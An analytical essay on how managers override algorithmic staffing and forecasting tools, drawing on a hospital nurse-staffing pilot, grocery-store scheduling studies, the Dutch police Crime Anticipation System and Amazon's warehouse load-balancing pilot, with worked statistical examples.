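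The objection applies more to how Hu and colleagues presented their results than to the software's advice. The day-ahead forecast could only add nurses, and the average recommendation was higher than the department's previous staffing. Leaders also decided whom to call. Park and Newbold's larger concern is future systems that cut costs without a person approving each step, and the pilot provides no evidence about those.

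Hu and colleagues' data can answer part of the objection because they include how long patients waited, how long treatment took and how many people left without being seen. The hospital could also use these records to check whether the increase in waiting fell mainly on the sickest patients, which an average would hide. But Hu and colleagues did not measure missed care, medical errors, deaths or burnout, though they acknowledge that frequently calling staff in at short notice could increase stress and errors.

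A ward with full adherence could still have too few nurses. Park and Newbold cite a survey of 122 acute hospitals in the United Kingdom in which 81.9% of wards met the recommended ratio of nurses to beds during the day, but the hospitals were still 4,128 hours (about 12%) short of the 35,698 hours of nursing that patients needed. A forecast of patient numbers can have the same weakness if it leaves out how much care each patient needs.

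Park and Newbold recommend measuring how long nursing tasks take before and after introducing new software, and reporting missed care alongside workload. They also want hospitals to record what each system is set to optimise and who approved that goal. At Hackensack, this record could have included how many minutes of waiting the hospital would accept to save the cost of a nurse.

### Overrides in 500 grocery stores

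Shops provide more evidence on overrides because large chains repeat similar staffing decisions in hundreds of places. In the working paper *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (2022, since revised), Kwon, Raman and Tamayo studied a large grocery retailer whose managers could override the software that forecasts demand and draws up work schedules. They examined whether head office should allow this. According to Harvard Business School, they used five years of administrative records from more than 500 stores.

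This study is much closer to staffing than the experiments with stock and prices. The researchers related managers' overrides to store performance. In *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, Kwon (2024) describes the study as examining how managers can increase labour productivity by overriding the software.

Higher productivity can come with lower profit. Suppose a store sells $10,000 of goods in a day with 100 hours of work, or $100 an hour. If the manager cuts ten hours and sales fall to $9,200, productivity rises to about $102 an hour. But if the store keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, and wages are $15 an hour, it loses $200 on the missing sales and saves only $150 in wages.

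Simple comparisons of override records can also give overrides too much credit. A manager who knows about a street festival might override the schedule to add staff, and the store might then have an excellent day, but the festival would have raised sales anyway. Comparing each store only with itself would not solve this, because the festival affects the same days as the override. The car-parts study described earlier, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, could avoid this problem because it tested overrides in an experiment.

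Managers' success in one task may not carry over to another. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* reports on a study of 30 million product forecasts, mostly about goods rather than people, from an AI supplier and a major European grocery retailer. Planners' changes to the forecasts did not improve accuracy on average. A store manager who changes a schedule, however, may know something more useful than tomorrow's sales, such as which employees work well together or who has an exam.

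Some overrides may also make a schedule fit demand less closely but suit the staff better. In another part of the dissertation, Kwon and Raman examine how inconsistent schedules can make employees late or absent more often. Suppose the software moves a cashier's shift from 9 o'clock to 11 because it forecasts a late rush, and the manager moves it back because the cashier has to collect a child from school. The schedule then fits the forecast less closely, but the store is better off than if the cashier had missed the later shift.

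*Managing Labor in Retail Stores and Supply Chain* reports that managers override commercial scheduling systems 66% of the time. The article is by C5i, an analytics company that Raman advises. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an override. If a weekly schedule has 100 shifts and managers have a 1% chance of changing each one, about 63% of schedules will contain at least one change. Managers could therefore override most schedules while keeping almost every shift the system proposed.

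The article also reports that forecasts of the labour a retailer needs can be less than 1% wrong for a whole year but up to 50% wrong for a single hour. Both figures can describe the same forecast. If a store is open for 5,000 equally busy hours a year and each hour's forecast is independently wrong by 50%, the typical error for the year is 50% / √5,000, or about 0.7%. A forecast that looks excellent to head office might therefore often be badly wrong for the manager. Before attributing frequent overrides to stubbornness, a retailer should check the forecast's accuracy over the hours that managers have to staff.

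### What chance absences reveal

Even with a perfect sales forecast, a manager can't work out how many employees a shop needs. The manager knows what another employee would cost, but not how much more the shop would sell with one. Past sales are a poor guide to this for the same reason that past queue records are: shops schedule more people when they expect more customers.

Fisher, Gallino and Netessine, in *Setting Retail Staffing Levels*, got around this by using random differences between planned and actual staffing. Suppose a shop plans ten employees for each of two similar Saturdays. Everyone comes to work on one of them, and sales are $20,000. On the other, an employee falls ill, and sales are $19,400. Two days prove little, but if the same difference appears on average over hundreds of days, the tenth employee is worth about $600 in sales. In its simplest form, the calculation for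 each store is

sales = expected sales under the plan + *b* × (actual staff − planned staff) + chance,

where *b* is the effect of one employee.

If the shop keeps 40 cents of each dollar after paying for the goods, the tenth employee brings in $240, which is worthwhile if a day's work costs $150. In another shop, an absence might reduce sales by only $200, or $80 after paying for the goods, so the same employee would cost more than they brought in. Most retailers set staffing in proportion to forecast revenue, so these two shops would get the same number of employees if their forecasts were the same. That rule can also trap a shop in the kind of self-fulfilling forecast described earlier.

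The method works only if the differences in staffing are due to chance. A snowstorm can keep both employees and customers at home, making an absence look more costly than it was. When a manager sees a crowd and calls in another employee, staffing and sales are both higher that day. Researchers have to separate these cases from ordinary sickness. A sudden absence may also do more harm than scheduling one fewer employee, because nobody has had time to rearrange the work.

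Fisher and colleagues therefore tested their estimates by changing the staffing in a few stores, and the retailer then adopted the method throughout the chain. Revenue rose by 4.5% over six months in 168 stores. They estimated that profit rose by nearly $7.4 million a year, or about $44,000 per store. Extra staff were most valuable in stores with high potential demand, competitors nearby and experienced managers. The study gives retailers an estimate of what a missing employee costs, which the newsvendor rule requires, but it doesn't measure whether managers trusted a forecast.

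Emergency departments need a similar estimate for waiting times. Hu and colleagues calculated that patients waited 2 minutes longer for each nurse below the recommended number, and another 2.3 minutes when staffing was more than 20% below it. These shortages were not random. For example, nurses may be hardest to find on a holiday weekend, when patients may also wait longer for other reasons.

The calculation also held the number of nurses on duty constant. If 20 nurses are working and the shortage grows from two to three, the recommendation must have risen from 22 to 23. The 2 extra minutes of waiting therefore partly reflect the software's forecast of how busy the department would be. When the shortage stayed the same, each additional surge nurse went with 1.17 minutes more waiting. Removing a surge nurse increases the shortage by one and reduces the number on duty by one, so the estimated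 effect is 2.02 − 1.17, or about 0.85 minutes more waiting, though this estimate is also imprecise.

Sick calls on the morning of a shift would provide a better comparison. Suppose the software recommends 22 nurses for each of two similar shifts and 20 agree to work each, but two call in sick before one of them. The average difference in waiting times over many such pairs would show how much the two nurses affected waits. The hospital would have to exclude weeks with a flu outbreak, because flu could increase both sick calls and the number of patients. It would also need to record both how many nurses agreed to work and how many arrived.

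## Accounts from inside Dutch police stations and Amazon warehouses

Nursing leaders at Hackensack used a short form to report why they had departed from a recommendation, but the form can't record the discussion behind their answers. A researcher who spent 31 months with the Dutch police heard many such discussions about real decisions on where to send people, and internal Amazon messages that reached the press in 2026 contain others.

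### A weekly map of likely crimes

The Dutch police wanted to send patrols and specialised teams to places where crimes were about to happen. In 2012 they hired three data scientists, who built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), a program that predicts a week ahead where and when crimes are most likely. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) examines what happened to these predictions before they reached police managers. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) gives a full account of the same study.

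CAS covers frequent crimes that victims usually report, such as burglary and car theft. It divides the country into small squares and uses 47 facts about each one. Of these, 28 describe past crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 describe the population, such as the average house price. The police left out data about individuals to prevent profiling. The model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

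log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>47</sub>*x*<sub>47</sub>.

Here *p* is the probability of a crime in the square, the *x*'s are the 47 facts, and the *b*'s are weights that the model learns from three years of records. If the probability is high enough, the square appears in colour on a map, and a darker colour means a higher probability.

Police managers, who decide where patrols go, never really looked at the map. One told a colleague, "You lost me at http." Intelligence officers read it instead. These back-office staff had mainly searched police databases for colleagues, and they now turned the map into a weekly document that managers used to schedule officers. Later, patrols had to report at the end of a shift that they had visited the area, even if they had seen nothing there.

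Waardenburg observed the intelligence officers at one station in a large city for 565 hours from October 2016 to April 2019, visiting about three days a week in the second year. She sat beside them, helped with their database searches and explained CAS to newcomers. She also attended 47 management meetings and 123 shift briefings, and interviewed 33 intelligence officers, data scientists, managers and patrol officers.

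Fieldwork this long can reveal things that no staffing log contains, such as what each group believed the others were doing. The department had only about 15 employees, so the fieldwork can't show how common the same behaviour was elsewhere, although intelligence officers from other stations described similar difficulties at regional and national meetings. CAS was already in use when the fieldwork began, so the account of its first year or so relies partly on people's memories.

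### From 56 locations to two

At first the intelligence officers copied out everything. The map had a separate view for each four-hour period of the week and each of four crime types, so they had to make 168 selections. The finished lists averaged 28 periods and 56 locations. One officer said doing this well took a day or two. The managers found the lists too long and too vague, and tended to ignore them.

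The data scientists thought the intelligence officers should add context, such as whether the houses in a map square had poor locks or whether the likely burglars were drug users. Evaluators from the police academy had also recommended that the officers explain the causes of each prediction. One data scientist said the officers didn't need to understand the model to do this, because "they just get the maps".

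The intelligence officers therefore asked patrol officers about the locks, street lighting and residents in the predicted areas, and searched old crime reports. They cut the list to five periods and two locations, and added short explanations such as "mainly student houses". Managers liked the new version and gave the intelligence officers about 20 minutes at the start of regular management meetings.

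A station can't give special attention to 56 places, so somebody had to choose. The intelligence officers deleted predictions that made no sense to them, including burglary predictions when there had been no burglaries the week before, although it would have been simpler to keep the darkest squares. This probably removed some good predictions. Suppose a square has a burglary in 5% of weeks, ten times the average. Most of its weeks still have none, so one week without a burglary is very weak evidence about the next. CAS also took into account the number of burglaries in the previous two weeks, so the officers were counting the same burglary-free week twice.

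The intelligence officers had a stronger case about the timing of burglaries. A family that leaves home at 8 am and returns at 6 pm to a broken window can report only that the burglary happened between those times. The officers worked out that CAS recorded such burglaries at the start of the period, which would explain why it predicted so many for the morning. If ten families make this report, CAS counts ten burglaries between 8 am and noon. Spreading each burglary evenly over the ten hours gives four between 8 am and noon, four between noon and 4 pm, and two after that, so a morning-only patrol could miss most of them.

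The intelligence officers suggested a different calculation, but the data scientists replied that their own was the only scientifically proven method. The study does not report any test of which calculation came closer to the times of later burglaries. Such a test would have been fairly easy to run on burglaries whose exact time was known from an alarm or a witness.

Managers also told the intelligence officers that predictions would mean more to them with suspects attached, so the officers sometimes added the names of people who had been active in the area, in some cases with a photograph. The police had kept individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling, but the intelligence officers were now adding them back by hand, which an audit of the model alone would not have revealed.

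### Why nobody explained a red square

The intelligence officers asked the data scientists for a tool that would show why a square had turned red. One said that even the top three variables would help. Another explained that the reason affected what the police should do. Officers could patrol the area if the prediction came from its history of crime, but if it came from the residents' wealth, it might be better to warn them and suggest stronger locks.

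The data scientists sent a list of all the variables. This is feature transparency, which reduced people's errors in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment. It was less useful here because the intelligence officers had to explain a particular prediction to someone else. Someone who knows that CAS uses house prices still can't tell whether they had much effect on this week's red square.

Waardenburg concludes that the intelligence officers had reached a limit they could not get past, because even the model's makers could not understand how it produced its scores. This seems too strong for a logistic regression. Its score is a sum, so anyone who has the weights can calculate how much each fact raises or lowers a square's score compared with the average square. For example, a score might be 2.0 above average, with 1.1 coming from the number of recent burglaries, 0.6 from the short time since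 the last one, 0.5 from house prices and −0.2 from everything else. The software could have displayed the first three contributions.

The breakdown would have shown roughly whether a prediction came mostly from past crime or from the kind of people who lived in the area. It would not have identified the causes of burglary. High house prices, for example, might simply go with large gardens that hide a burglar from the street. The number of recent burglaries and the time since the last one also overlap, so the model could divide the weight between them in several ways and make nearly the same predictions.

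A large part of the problem was how the work was organised. The data scientists worked in another building and met with the intelligence officers about twice a year. They believed that machine learning should produce insights at a distance from ordinary police work. When an intelligence officer reported that CAS was predicting car break-ins where cars were not allowed, a data scientist answered that the place was a car park, a disagreement that a patrol could have settled by driving past.

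### Whose judgment the patrols followed

The intelligence officers eventually stopped trying to interpret CAS. The head of their department told them that human intelligence was smarter than any algorithm, and the local IT desk built them an Excel tool for storing and sorting crime reports. The tool showed past patterns but made no predictions. The officers drew their own conclusions from it and sometimes looked at CAS afterwards. One described spotting a problem first and then finding that CAS supported the judgment. CAS predicted dozens of locations every week, so such support was probably easy to find.

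The managers didn't know about the change. The intelligence department deliberately kept its methods from them, and its presentation shrank to a single slide with brief advice and no source. Managers had shown little interest in explanations and often looked at their phones during them, but they generally did what the slide advised. One manager assumed that people who understood CAS had thought the advice through. In an email, managers gave burglary predictions as the reason for the decision to place a specialised team in one area for two weeks.

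The patrols were therefore relying mostly on the intelligence officers' judgment, while their managers believed an algorithm was guiding them. Some of that judgment was based on information from the patrols themselves. A patrol officer might tell an intelligence officer that the locks in a street were old, and a week later receive an instruction to watch that street. Anyone who took the instruction as independent confirmation would be making the mistake Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

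A log of how often managers followed advice would have been badly misleading at this station. It would have shown that they followed nearly all of it, although CAS by then had little influence on the advice.

The advice may still have been good. The intelligence officers used more sources than CAS did, and they knew the area better than the data scientists. While they were interpreting the predictions, burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, and the station won a national award for the largest reduction. Managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. But the station with the largest fall in any year probably had an unusually bad year before it, and Waardenburg suggests that criminals may have been moving from burglary to cybercrime. Even if better patrols caused part of the fall, nobody can say whether CAS or the officers who edited its predictions deserved the credit.

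A fair comparison would need a record of the places CAS flagged, the places where the intelligence officers wanted to send patrols, and the crimes that followed in both. It would also have to allow for burglaries that the patrols prevented, because a prevented burglary makes a correct prediction look wrong. The study has no such record, so it can't show how often the final advice departed from CAS or whether the departures helped.

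Waardenburg recommends rules and close monitoring to stop people who translate predictions from replacing those predictions with their own views. She also wants developers and users to work together from the start. A simpler step would be to label each piece of advice as a CAS prediction, a prediction with local information added, or the department's own analysis. An airport analyst who summarises forecasts for duty managers could do the same and keep the original number beside the edited one.

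### Moving Amazon's staff every three minutes

Amazon piloted software that sent staffing recommendations to warehouse managers, some of whom objected openly. Business Insider, an American news outlet, described the pilot in June and July 2026, using internal documents and messages on the chat service Slack. The programs included DOPLERS, which calculates staffing plans, and Full Facility Load Balancing, which recommends moving people between parts of the building during the day. Another program, Right Link Station, automatically records where support staff have checked in.

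According to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, a Swedish account of the June report, the load-balancing program uses package volumes, forecasts and other operating data, and recalculates about every three minutes. Amazon saw the most potential in loading packages into carts and containers for onward transport. This work takes up a large share of the hours in warehouses with robots, and employees lose time whenever packages stop reaching their station. Moving them to an overloaded station would use that time.

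Amazon projected in an internal analysis that large-scale use would save $193 million and nearly seven million working hours a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the dollar figure is probably just the hours multiplied by the cost of labour. Seven million hours is a year's work for about 3,400 full-time employees. Amazon would save the money only if it paid for fewer hours, for example by sending people home early or hiring fewer of them. Keeping the same people busier would move more packages but leave the wage bill unchanged. The cost of any packages sent late because of a bad reassignment would also have to be subtracted from the savings.

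Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) reports that Amazon disputed the figures, saying they were inaccurate and came from hypothetical models instead of real productivity. Amazon also said that managers remained in charge and that the tool gave them information faster.

Amazon's documents describe plans to introduce the technology at all of its robot-equipped fulfilment centres in North America, with a target of the end of the year, according to Dagens PS. In July, Amazon said it was so far testing the technology in only a small number of US warehouses and might still change its plans for a wider introduction.

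Leaked documents are good evidence of what Amazon's planners wanted and what particular managers complained about, but poor evidence of how often managers overrode the software. Amazon said the Slack channel included only a handful of managers and existed to collect feedback on the pilot. Managers who were happy with a recommendation had little reason to write there. Complaints from 10 managers could reflect a high override rate across 10 warehouses or a low rate across 100.

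### Brief dips and urgent work

IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the July report, describes the managers' objections. One was that the software overreacted to short drops in the number of packages and recommended moving workers away just before the work returned.

Some of this is likely in any system that recalculates every three minutes. Suppose ten people at a loading area can each handle 15 packages in three minutes, and an average of 150 arrive. If packages arrive independently, 135 or fewer will arrive in about 12% of three-minute periods by chance. A program that used only the latest period would recommend removing someone more than twice an hour, even with no change in the underlying workload. If the program averaged the last 15 minutes, a drop of at least 10% would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, but the program would take longer to detect a real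 drop. Amazon's program also uses forecasts, which may already filter out some of these dips.

Moving people also takes time. If another area is a four-minute walk away, a worker who goes there during a six-minute lull gets back two minutes late without having loaded anything. The software should recommend a move only when it expects the lull to outlast the round trip by enough to make the move worthwhile. The managers' complaint suggests that it did not always do so, though some managers may have noticed the bad moves and forgotten the good ones.

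Managers also said the software took people from areas where the work was urgent and prevented managers from reassigning idle staff. Some employees could not receive a new task while the different programs synchronised. One manager complained that automatic staffing changes left packages circulating around the building when they should have been processed the first time. A circulating package wastes more than the minute it takes to load, because it occupies the conveyor and someone else has to handle it later. An area can therefore look overstaffed for its own volume even though its workers are preventing a much larger problem elsewhere.

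None of the press accounts mentions the software showing reasons for a recommended move. Without reasons, a manager who is told to release two people can't tell whether the software has accounted for a large batch due in ten minutes. A message such as "volume down 12% for 15 minutes, next batch at 14:40" would let the manager check the recommendation against conditions on the floor, which would help as much in accepting good advice as in rejecting bad advice.

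Another manager doubted that the software accounted for how much individual workers differed. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports that the manager compared a tall, heavy man called Henry with Henrietta, a small woman of 67, and said that Henry was far better at chasing packages. For example, if workers load 100 packages an hour on average but the two who leave load 130 each, the area loses 260 packages an hour instead of the expected 200.

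The example also shows why an employer might not want to rely entirely on a manager's impression. It describes the workers' age, sex and size, but not how many packages either of them handled. Amazon could use each person's past output instead, but that would mean monitoring workers more closely. Or the software could recommend how many people to move and let the manager choose who goes, which would keep local knowledge in the decision without building it into the model.

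### Managers' reasons for keeping people

Some managers just wanted more people in their own area to keep its output up, while others believed the work needed more people than the software recommended. Their messages don't always show which motive they had.

A manager who fully accepts the forecast may still have a reason to ignore the recommendation. Suppose an area's need for workers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. If a missing worker costs Amazon three times as much as an idle one, the newsvendor rule gives a staffing level of about 11.3. But the manager may have to answer for every delay in the area, while the cost of idle time is spread over the whole warehouse. If the manager considers a missing worker nine times as bad as an idle one, the same rule gives about 12.6. Judging managers on the whole building's results would remedy this, as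 it would for the terminal managers who are reluctant to lend a crew.

According to IT之家, Amazon also acknowledges in its documents that some warehouses had too many staff and that people edited time records to hide hours or used loopholes in the system. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* partly blames the lack of safeguards to ensure managers followed the recommendations.

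Hidden hours could do more damage than an open override because they can corrupt the data behind later recommendations. If 12 people load 1,200 packages in an hour but the records show only ten, each appears to have loaded 120 packages instead of 100. When the software next forecasts 1,200 packages, it plans for ten people, who can load only 1,000. The manager sees the shortage, concludes that the software always recommends too few people, and hides the hours of two more workers. Amazon could break this cycle by protecting the time records while leaving staffing decisions to managers.

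### From advice to enforcement

Amazon's planners, by contrast, wrote that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best models. They planned to track overrides more closely and to limit how far managers could depart from the software's advice. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reports that the company's roadmaps made "hard enforcement" the goal for 2026. One measure of success was a fall in manual staffing interventions.

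The company had taken a similar approach to buying stock. According to Reworked, Amazon's vendor managers at first used predictions of how many units to hold in each region as one input to their decisions. In 2015, this became the "Hands off the Wheel" programme. Senior managers set high targets for the share of decisions made without human action, and discouraged manual changes. AWS's *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics* describes a labour-planning platform at more than 100 North American sorting centres that is moving the organisation towards "hands-off-the-wheel" planning.

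People are harder to manage this way than stock, because a worker sent to the wrong place can lose ten minutes walking back, and workers may know that a batch is about to arrive. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement in a warehouse, a manager asked for someone to turn it off at once and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes. The exchange shows that enforcement had been active in at least one test, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that managers make the final staffing decisions. Amazon replied that the documents came from an early stage and did not describe how the system works now.

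There is a reasonable case for enforcing some recommendations. Suppose the software moves two people from receiving to sorting and two others from sorting to loading. If the sorting manager complies but the receiving manager refuses, sorting is left two people short. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet analysed this problem, in which partly followed advice can be worse than none. Amazon could solve it without forcing either manager to comply, by moving people only after both managers accept.

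The number of manual interventions is a poor measure of the result, because Amazon could reduce it to zero by removing the override button, however good or bad the recommendations were. The count would be informative only alongside the hours worked, the packages delayed and some measure of how employees were coping with being moved.

### Measuring accuracy without enforcing everything

According to one of Amazon's documents, nobody could meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. This is true of only some parts of the system.

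Amazon can check its package forecast for a building without relying on enforcement, by comparing the predicted number with the number that arrived, as with passenger arrivals. Forecasts for a single area are harder to check because the flow into loading depends on how many people are working in sorting. The company can still record how many people were in each area and compare periods with similar staffing.

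Amazon could also test the complaint about brief dips without enforcing the program's recommendations. It could run the program without showing the recommendations to anyone, then count how often the program recommended removing a worker and then adding one back within ten minutes. If that happened with 40% of removals, the managers would be right about the problem, and engineers could try longer averages on the same data until these reversals became rare.

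It is harder to tell whether a recommended move would have helped, and here Amazon has a point. Managers are more likely to follow recommendations they already agree with, so comparing followed moves with rejected ones compares different situations as well as different decisions. But enforcing every recommendation doesn't solve this, because Amazon would no longer see what happens when people don't follow the software.

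One way to make the comparison is for each warehouse to choose at random, before every shift, whether managers get no recommendations, recommendations they can refuse, or recommendations they must follow. The results should cover the whole building, because a move that helps loading may hurt sorting. If the average labour needed per 1,000 packages were 20.0 hours without recommendations, 19.4 with optional ones and 19.6 with enforced ones, both the software and the managers' overrides would be useful. If the last two figures were instead 19.8 and 19.2, the overrides would be wasting hours. Results from enforced shifts alone could not show whether the overrides help.

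Amazon could also learn a good deal without forcing anyone to do anything. It could hide a random fifth of the recommendations and see what managers do unprompted. Suppose they make the recommended move 60% of the time when they see the recommendation and 20% of the time when they don't, and the building processes an average of eight more packages in the following half-hour when the recommendation is visible. If the recommendation affects output only by prompting the move, and never puts a manager off making it, the average benefit of a prompted move is

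8 / (0.60 − 0.20) = 20 packages.

This estimate applies only to moves that managers make because of the recommendation. It does not cover the moves they would refuse, which Amazon most wants to know about.

Amazon could also test the software during the planned expansion. If it introduces the software in a few warehouses at a time, it could choose the order at random and compare the warehouses that have the software with those still waiting. This would cause little extra delay, since most warehouses would have to wait anyway. The test would also last long enough to show effects that a single shift can't, such as more people quitting because they never know where they will be working.

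Amazon would have to carry out some of the disputed recommendations to judge them, though it could limit this to moves that are safe and easy to reverse. A manager who disagreed would record a reason, and the computer would then choose at random between the manager's decision and the software's. After several hundred cases, Amazon could compare the results for each kind of objection. For example, the software's choice might lose an average of four minutes of work when managers had objected because of a brief dip, but gain six when they had only wanted to keep people in reserve. Amazon should then change how the software responds to dips and be firmer with managers who want to hold people in reserve.
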